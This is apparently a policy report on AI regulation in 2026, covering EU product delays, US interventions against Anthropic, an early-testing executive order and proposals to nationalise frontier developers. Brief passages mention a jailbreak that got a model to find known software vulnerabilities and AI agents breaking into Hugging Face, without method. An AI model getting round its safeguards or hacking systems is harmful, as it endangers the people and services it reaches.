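Meta cited regulatory uncertainty when it declined to release an advanced model in the EU, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). Google introduced AI-written summaries of search results in the United States in May 2024 but did not offer them in Europe at first. CEPA, a research institute, reports that Google, Apple and Meta have blamed such delays on data protection law, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It adds that many European policymakers suspect the companies of delaying products to make a political point.

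That suspicion affects GovAI's count, which draws on public sources, including the companies' own explanations. If some of those explanations are political, the count of 56 is too high. But if the companies were only protesting, the cases would probably not be so concentrated in images and sound, where the problems with personal data are greater. At least some of the legal difficulty is therefore likely to be real.

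Comparing the EU with the UK also supports the argument for clear rules. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, yet the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Delays became less common over time, perhaps because regulators clarified the rules or companies hired more compliance staff. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that American national security restrictions may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

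GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months covered by the data, and the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026).

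The companies had built these models and were selling them elsewhere, so Europeans got access late or, in some cases, not at all. This would reduce innovation only if lower European revenue led companies to do less research, or if European businesses could not build products because they lacked the models. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

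### What carries over to frontier developers

The French and app studies mostly cover small companies, for which a fixed cost can determine whether a project is worthwhile. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt such companies from their main duties, and new frontier developers already have to spend very large sums on computing power. The findings on entry are therefore weak evidence about the effect of binding rules on the number of frontier developers.

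They are more relevant to the thousands of businesses that build products on frontier models, some of which the AI Act regulates directly. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, while 60% said they had not. Users may have been better off without some of the removed features, such as any removed after a safety check.

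For the largest companies, delay is probably the main cost. If a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a company with $60 billion in annual sales, a month's delay would postpone about $500 million in sales, roughly a thousand times the €400,000 compliance estimate. The company would lose much of that permanently if customers went to a rival, but much less if the rule delayed its rivals too. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, therefore threatens innovation more than requiring disclosure does, unless officials decide quickly.

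Europe's delayed model releases and the changes that small companies report are documented, though their causes are partly uncertain. The claims that the AI Act will keep future models out of Europe and that American state laws will slow frontier research are still predictions, as is OpenAI's warning that California's rules would help Chinese developers.

### Fixed rules and company-written frameworks

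A framework that a company writes for itself should cost less to follow than a uniform rule, because the company can choose the cheapest way to control each risk. It is also easier to update. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes research that calls the EU's rules a "rigidity trap", too cumbersome to adapt as the technology changes.

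In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as 송 reports. This gives companies more time, but a company that prepared early spent money before it had to. Investors gain less from a fixed rule if they expect its deadline to move.

A company's own framework can leave it just as uncertain. For example, OpenAI had to work out its safeguards for Astra during a partial pause. An agreed standard might have shortened the pause, if anyone had known enough to write one in advance. Smaller developers may also prefer following a published list of steps to paying experts to design their own.

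Fixed rules lose much of their advantage when each government writes different ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds broad agreement on how to regulate frontier AI, but continuing disputes among countries and among American states over key definitions and what the rules should cover. Shared definitions would remove the cost of complying with several sets of rules and still let each company choose its own safeguards.

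## US government intervention in AI companies in 2026

The United States still has no federal law written for frontier AI, but the Trump administration intervened in the industry several times in 2026. It used procurement law to exclude Anthropic from military work and export controls to restrict two of the company's models. It also invited frontier developers to submit models for early testing, and Trump raised the idea of the government owning shares in the developers.

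### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

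In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

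Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

| Legal power | What it allows | What Hegseth did |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Making a company accept orders for national defence and fill them before others | Threatened to use it |
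| Section 3252, a military procurement law | Excluding a supplier from sensitive national security systems that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert | Designated Anthropic |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluding a supplier, potentially from all federal contracts, because someone might manipulate its product | Designated Anthropic |

The Defense Production Act would have given the government the most control, because officials would have decided what Anthropic supplied and on what terms. The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for a product that a company already sells. It is less clear that officials can also use the Act to remove a seller's conditions of use, and no court had to decide because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as essential to national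 security and the other treated it as a danger.

Before 2026 the government had rarely used either supply-chain law. Lawfare, a legal publication, identified only one public use, in September 2025. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a company without notice or a chance to respond, according to the think tank CFR, but only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She held that the statute covers covert acts such as sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had not explained why a milder measure, such as changing supplier, would not have been enough. Its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all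 dealings with Anthropic.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included an email to Amodei the day after the designation, in which the official who had written the Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic as a threat said "we are very close here" on a new contract. Anthropic expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took effect.

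Anthropic cited the steel seizure case of 1952 to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic had not shown that Trump had clearly exceeded his authority, but on other grounds she still blocked agencies from carrying out the order. The steel ruling protects a company's property, whereas the government was refusing to be Anthropic's customer, which it is generally free to do.

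Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and that the majority held that the person's motives do not matter. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber".

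The majority also disagreed with Lin about free speech. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its work with the company. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. This timeline is a good reason to doubt that the company's general advocacy caused the designation, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed a national security label to end a contract that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help wind down. The majority answered that contractors might still build Claude into systems they supplied.

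In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate deception. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so under the majority's reading a developer's status could depend largely on whether it accepts the Pentagon's terms. The technology trade association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

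In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The military context may have helped the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before. In mid-November the case was still open and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain despite Lin's ruling.

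The Pentagon sought operational direction, one of the steps of state control, but did not get it. It can exclude Claude, but it has not made Anthropic supply the model on the Pentagon's terms. A safety law like SB 53 would have made no difference, because the dispute was about how the military uses a model, not how a company tests one. A law prohibiting mass surveillance with AI and lethal autonomous warfare might have prevented the dispute, because Anthropic could then have accepted the "all lawful uses" clause without giving up its two restrictions.

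The dispute also differs from the pledge game, in which companies face penalties for breaking promises. The government penalised this company for keeping one, which gives other developers a reason not to make similar promises.

### The executive order on early testing

On 2 June Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists three things that developers can then do:

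- Work with the government to find out whether a model reaches that level.
- Give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
- Help officials choose which partners get early access.

The executive order on AI imposes no compulsory commitments on developers. UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes it as stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement". The order's binding instructions are for officials. Several agencies had 60 days to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws, including against people who use AI to break into computers, according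 to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

An earlier, more demanding draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft and OpenAI supported it. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, and PBS quoted him as saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China and other countries. Even a voluntary programme was therefore open to lobbying by some of the companies it would cover.

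The order provides only for reporting, the first step of state control, and only by companies that agree to it. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. If Congress later made the review compulsory, officials would already have a test and a threshold. The system would be less useful against other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because the order covers only hacking ability.

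A statute would have given the government more power, because a president alone cannot create a licensing system for AI models. It could also have protected developers, for example by letting them release a model if officials had not objected by a deadline. The order gives no such assurance to a company that hands over a model. Its clause about licensing limits how officials may interpret that section of the order, but does not change the government's powers under other laws.

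### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those other powers when it sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

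Export controls let the government require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology leave the country. They can also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. The government had often used these controls on AI chips. Using them to restrict who could use a commercial AI model was an escalation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

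The directive did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. But as Stan (2026) explains in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company could not reliably tell foreign nationals from Americans in real time. An account registered in Texas might belong to a French student, and a company account might have users of a dozen nationalities. The only sure way to comply that evening was to disable both models for all customers. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

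Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company wrote that the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood officials to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. In the example Anthropic reviewed, someone asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

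Anthropic complied but objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Officials could reply that the same weakness is more dangerous in a more capable model, and that a few harmless findings don't show what a skilled attacker could achieve. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the government's evidence.

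Anthropic had already cooperated with the kind of testing the executive order encourages. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards, and together they spent thousands of hours on it. None of the outside testers found a general way to defeat the safeguards. This cooperation may have made the model safer, but it did not prevent the directive. Officials had promised nothing in return for what they learned about the model, so they were free to restrict it three days after the launch.

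The restriction was temporary. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, but its statement included no conditions it had to meet and no deadline for officials to decide. A company in that position doesn't know whether to fix the model, verify its users' nationalities or wait.

The government's furthest intervention in 2026 was deciding who may use a model. This is the licensing step, and the government took it without an AI licensing law. Anthropic's statement did not dispute that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but it asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

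Such a statute would have empowered and limited the government. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, for example, officials would have decided before the launch. This would have delayed Fable 5 but spared customers from losing a model they had started to use. The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would have set a much higher bar for intervention, which a few minor software flaws would not have met.

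However, either law might have made no difference if it left export controls available as an alternative. Unlike Truman in the steel case, the Commerce Department relied on powers Congress had already granted. To prevent another such directive, Congress would probably have to require officials to use the new process for commercial AI models, or add similar safeguards to export control law.

### Proposals for public ownership

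In the same month, politicians and companies discussed giving the government or the public a share in AI developers. The proposals had very different legal status, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes:

| Status | Source | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | Trump, 5 June | Possible government stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
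| Company proposal | OpenAI, April | A public wealth fund that gives citizens a stake in growth from AI |
| Bill | Senator Bernie Sanders, announced 2 June | A one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' stock, paid in shares |
| Completed deals | Trump administration, since January 2025 | Stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel, but no frontier developer as of June |

Hours after Sacks warned against nationalisation, Trump told reporters that the arrangement would be a "partnership in this revolution" and "a beautiful thing". The remark changed nobody's legal rights, but it was more than idle talk, because his administration's existing stakes show that it is willing to become a shareholder.

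Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a 5% stake like the one OpenAI has proposed would be worth about $48 billion, and the 50% stake Sanders has proposed would be worth about $480 billion.

The difference in control would be even larger. A 5% stake in OpenAI would not by itself let the government choose any directors, because the nonprofit's special shares carry that right, whereas Sanders's bill includes board seats. The bill would also require the companies to hand over the shares without payment, unlike an ordinary share purchase. Lichtenberg warns that buying into companies that lose billions of dollars a year could amount to a bailout. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

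In 2026, plans for the US government to take shares in frontier AI companies remained proposals. A negotiated stake would need the company's agreement, though a company that depends on officials for contracts and export permission may find it hard to refuse. Taking half of a company through a tax, without its consent, would need an act of Congress, and the companies would probably argue in court that the tax was an unlawful seizure of property.

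These proposals mainly aim to share the wealth that AI creates, and a settled safety law would do little to change that. It could matter more for the other aim of Sanders's bill, which is to block harmful decisions. If officials could refuse to license a dangerous model, the government would not need to own half of the developer to block it.

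## Arguments over whether regulation prevents or invites nationalisation

In 2026 the US government restricted, excluded and threatened AI companies but did not take one over. No government has nationalised a frontier developer, so nobody can compare takeovers of regulated and unregulated AI companies. The debate instead relies on forecasts, legal analysis and opinion, often from people with a stake in the outcome, such as investors, former officials and AI executives. Their arguments help explain how a takeover might happen but are weak evidence of how likely one is.

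### Three causal claims

The participants disagree about what causes governments to take over companies. Most of their arguments rest on one of three claims.

| Claim | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are a substitute for takeover | Binding rules give the public and officials enough control, so they stop asking for ownership | Fewer calls for nationalisation after a strong safety law |
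| Rules are a stepping stone to takeover | A regulator gathers information, experts and legal powers that a later government can use | More takeovers where a regulator already exists |
| Rules make little difference | Governments take over when they need a technology for defence or when its owners are about to fail | Takeovers after wars and crashes, with or without regulation |

All three could be partly true. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a serious AI accident and a 15% chance of a war or financial crash, and that only one of these can happen. If the government takes over the companies in 40% of such crises, the chance of a takeover is 12%. A safety law that cuts the chance of an accident to 5% reduces the total chance of a crisis from 30% to 20%. But the law also creates a regulator, which may make a takeover easier. If the government now takes over in 50% of crises, the chance of a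 takeover falls to 10%, but if it takes over in more than 60%, the law has made a takeover more likely.

If accidents account for only 3 of the original 30 percentage points, and the law cuts that to 1, the break-even figure drops from 60% to about 43%. A safety law can do less to prevent takeovers the more they depend on war and financial trouble, so its side effects matter more. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

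### Rules as a substitute

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein makes a specific version of the substitute claim in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), arguing that the Pentagon would never have threatened Anthropic if Congress had already set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Such rules would bind the government as well as the company, so the argument does not extend easily to a law like SB 53.

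The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards much closer control:

- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or jump in capability.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models.
- A Chinese breakthrough or another geopolitical shock threatens America's advantage.

Reporting rules directly address late discovery, and safety rules could make a dangerous model easier to manage, but neither does much about military dependence or a breakthrough in China.

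The people now calling for nationalisation also want things that safety rules do not provide. Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, begins *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* with the draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers. He treats the bill's high threshold for blocking a model as evidence that the company cannot be trusted. A stricter bill would have removed this evidence, but he also objects to a few "oligarchs" owning a technology that could eliminate white-collar jobs and is becoming part of the security state. He calls ownership "a sovereignty question", which testing requirements would not settle.

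David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also traces the demand for public ownership to economic fears. He opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the largest AI companies, but admits that it appeals even to conservatives. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks blames chief executives who predicted mass job losses without explaining AI's benefits. If he is right, a safety law would calm only part of the public's fear. Trump's idea of sharing AI profits with citizens is meant to address the economic fears, since he expects it to make people like AI better.

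The closest experimental evidence is that modest environmental programmes can reduce demand for stricter regulation. However, participants in those experiments considered how strictly to regulate companies, not whether the state should own them.

### Rules as a stepping stone

Biden's 2023 order on AI used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in 2026 involved a stronger part of the same Act. Rozenshtein points out that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. This is the clearest recent example of a modest rule helping a later government to demand more. The order's effect was limited, though, because a court could still find a particular demand unlawful, and Hegseth could have made his threat without it.

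The Cairo Review notes that a draft safety bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It interprets this as early contingency planning rather than an immediate policy.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who wrote the Convergence Analysis essay on soft nationalisation, expect the government to add controls gradually as its security concerns grow. They illustrate this with three imagined crises:

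| Imagined crisis | Government response |
|---|---|
| In 2027, rival states hire away top American researchers | Travel limits for key researchers and permanent officials inside companies |
| In 2029, China gains a lead in autonomous weapons | Security clearances, government seats on boards and permits for advanced chips |
| In 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes targeted bioweapons easy to design | Purchase of the whole startup and a ban on similar private research |

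Cheng and Katzke do not claim any of these is likely. They expect such controls to satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly all cases, with full nationalisation as a last resort. Their account therefore supports the stepping-stone claim if "takeover" means state control, and the substitute claim if it means state ownership.

Sacks warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, and that a government-run AI could rewrite history, carry out mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. According to the R Street Institute, he also told conservatives to think more carefully about the regulations they were considering. Sacks gives reasons to fear nationalisation, but little evidence that regulation would cause it.

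Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that government control of AI would replace competition with political favours. He draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under pressure to protect the companies it regulates. Kahn later ran the board that controlled American airlines' routes and fares, and concluded that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. The airline example is a useful warning about single-industry regulators, but it counts against the claim that regulation is a stepping stone to nationalisation, because decades of close airline regulation ended in deregulation rather than state ownership.

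A government can also intervene heavily without an AI regulator, as the US government did against Anthropic in 2026, mainly through procurement law and export controls. The Cairo Review argues that in the dispute over Fable 5, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a decision because nobody had settled who could restrict a model. It expects this gap to create pressure for more government powers, so a lack of rules can also lead towards nationalisation.

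### War, financial failure and Aschenbrenner's forecast

In the best-known forecast of a government takeover, regulation is almost irrelevant. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be leading a project to build superintelligence. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

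| Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own | Partly right: AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI rated Astra a critical cyber risk |
| Heavy involvement by national security agencies | Partly right: the National Security Agency reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos model, but the Pentagon has excluded the company |
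| Leading companies "voluntarily" merge into a national effort | Has not happened |
| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | Has not happened |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Has not happened |

The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. It is also hard to disprove. Aschenbrenner wrote that the project need not be "literal nationalization" and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so a large enough set of defence contracts might count as fulfilling the forecast.

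Aschenbrenner thinks rules won't prevent government control, for two main reasons. He doubts that a private company can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also expects AI to improve so fast at the decisive stage that officials will have to make life-or-death choices every week, while regulators need years to agree on tests and standards. He accepts that regulation may be appropriate if progress is slower. His conclusion therefore depends on the speed of AI development, which a binding limit on pace, like the one Dario Amodei has proposed, would be meant to slow.

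Some industry leaders also think that something other than safety rules would cause nationalisation. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Palantir's chief executive predicted nationalisation if Silicon Valley took white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Palantir sells software to the military, so it benefits if other companies cooperate. Futurism reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better if a government project built AGI, but that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

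Financial failure could also lead to nationalisation. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that frontier models are expensive to train, lose their lead within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. If investors gave up on the two companies, they propose that the government turn the companies' research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that any public bailout should bring public ownership.

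American history supports the link between financial crises and state ownership. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Harrell (2025) writes that by the mid-1930s a federal rescue agency owned stakes in about half of the country's banks. The government took a majority stake in the bank Continental Illinois in 1984 and shares in General Motors and several banks in 2008 and 2009. Since the 1950s it has usually planned to sell such stakes after the crisis.

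Banks were already closely regulated, yet some still ended up in state ownership. When Continental Illinois collapsed, the government took a stake through an existing regulator, the agency that insured bank deposits, whose powers and expertise probably made the rescue easier.

Schneier and Sanders wrote in August 2026, when technology shares were falling. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its revenue has grown quickly. The failure they imagined therefore does not look close, but it remains possible because the company has made large commitments to buy computing power.

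### Whether a takeover would work

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, so it would have to pay to nationalise an AI company. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that taking half of a company's shares is plainly such a taking, even if the government calls it a tax. Buying all of Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion would cost nearly five times Congress's whole research and development portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at roughly $200 billion.

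Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing and suggests using the Defense Production Act. The Act is a poor fit because it no longer includes a power to seize property, and its power to make companies accept contracts is largely untested. Rozenshtein explains that a demand for Claude on new contract terms would have some legal support, while a demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its restrictions would look more like an order for a product that doesn't exist. Forced retraining could also violate the company's freedom of speech.

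The government faces fewer legal obstacles if the owners consent. Harrell notes that Intel gave the government a 9.9% stake in 2025 in a deal that sped up federal payments to the company and released it from some obligations. A company that formally agrees is unlikely to sue, even if it felt it had little choice. Somin considers this kind of pressure less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation.

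Regulation faces a lower constitutional barrier than government ownership, though companies challenge it on similar grounds. According to Lawfare, xAI challenged a California law that requires it to disclose information about its AI, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the general disclosures threatened any secrets. xAI has appealed.

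Buying a company's shares would not guarantee that its staff stayed. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard), a former technical employee of a frontier developer writes that the most valuable researchers know things that nobody has written down, can easily find other jobs, and are often rich enough not to need one. Schneier and Sanders would put these researchers on civil service pay, which would make them more likely to leave unless a crash had also cut salaries elsewhere.

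In jhallard's imagined takeover, officials first demand an existing model, which falls behind its rivals within three months. They then force the company to retrain a newer one. Staff comply but stop working late, and three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors worry that the government will seize the company's technology, so the company struggles to raise money for the computing power it has agreed to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats and adds security clearances and paperwork. By the time officials control the company, the best models are being made elsewhere.

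This is a thought experiment, and each step could go differently. Staff might stay because they felt patriotic, especially in a war, or because every rival was under the same control. The argument is also weaker if the government only wants to stop a dangerous model, since a slowdown would then be part of the aim.

The companies' dependence on outside suppliers further complicates a takeover. AI developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. A government that owned Anthropic would still need contracts with these suppliers, and buying them too would be expensive, since Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion when Cheng and Katzke wrote in 2024. But the same dependence lets officials control a developer without owning it, by pressing its suppliers to delay chips or electricity.

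Automation may remove the protection that researchers give a company against a takeover. If AI does most of the research, jhallard suggests, a company might depend on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers. Governments have long experience of managing executives through contracts, board seats and personal liability. A government that waited a few years could therefore find a takeover easier, even if the law stayed the same.

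### China's control without ownership

The Chinese government can direct AI companies in ways that the American government cannot. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and says the tools include model registration, data rules, security reviews, Communist Party channels, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. Officials can make a private company serve national goals, so they have less need to own it.

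China also has reasons to avoid formal seizure. Its leading developers depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and open research, and a takeover could drive away the people who make them valuable. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider nationalisation only in extreme cases, such as a crisis over Taiwan or an indispensable company resisting guidance. Even then, Beijing would probably tighten licences and place more officials inside the company first.

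China is the best current example of rules substituting for ownership. Its AI companies remain private, but the state still gets much of what ownership would give it, so the example offers little reassurance to people who fear state power. It is also little help in predicting how a rule would work in the United States, where a company can challenge officials in court.

The United States and China may each tighten control over their AI companies in response to the other, whatever safety rules they have at home. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let a company's values limit its use of AI, while many Americans regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised.

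### Four designs between private and state ownership

Several proposals would give the public more control over AI companies, or more of their profits, without full nationalisation. They pose different risks of harming innovation and enabling abuses of power.

| Design | Effect on innovation | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting public stakes | Small loss of profit for investors | Officials go easy on companies whose shares the public owns |
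| Licensed utility | Stable funding, but less room for new companies and methods | Officials use the licence as a threat |
| Public-private consortium | Shared computing power, but little competition | A few officials and executives control the most powerful AI |
| Independent regulator with limits on executive orders | Cost and delay of approval | Lower, if courts and Congress uphold the limits |

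The policy analyst S. Yash Kalash sets out the most detailed design for non-voting stakes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026). Kalash would put the shares in a public fund separate from the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them. The fund would have few or no votes, and the companies would get no protection from lawsuits, competition law or bankruptcy. In the earlier hold-up example, where a data centre costing 100 returns 180, a 5% stake would cost the other owners 9, which should not deter many investors.

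Giving up votes does not remove the government's financial interest. If a public fund owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund $5 billion. Schneier and Nathan Sanders warn in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that such stakes would encourage officials to remove regulations and suppress competition. Kalash accepts that companies might offer shares as political insurance, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, raises the same suspicion. Altman has reportedly suggested that all the leading companies should contribute 5%. This would give officials less reason to favour one of them, but officials would still gain by protecting the whole group from newcomers.

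A licensed utility would accept close supervision in return for a secure place in the market. According to Lockwood, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre, proposes combining utility-style regulation with publicly owned data centres and models. Utility rules suit products that change slowly, such as electricity, so they suit data centres better than AI models, whose design changes every few months. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) complains that government-minded proposals often rely on ideas about AI that are already six months old. Licences can also become political weapons. Thierer gives the example of the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage.

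In a public-private consortium, the leading companies, cloud providers and government would build the most powerful models together. Aschenbrenner favours something like this, partly because companies that are no longer racing each other could delay a model for safety. But one group would choose which research to pursue, with no rival to expose its mistakes. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and military officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent abuse, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Somin thinks that a government monopoly would make dangerous AI more dangerous by concentrating it in politicians' hands. Some supporters of public ownership share part of this concern. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership does not guarantee democratic control.

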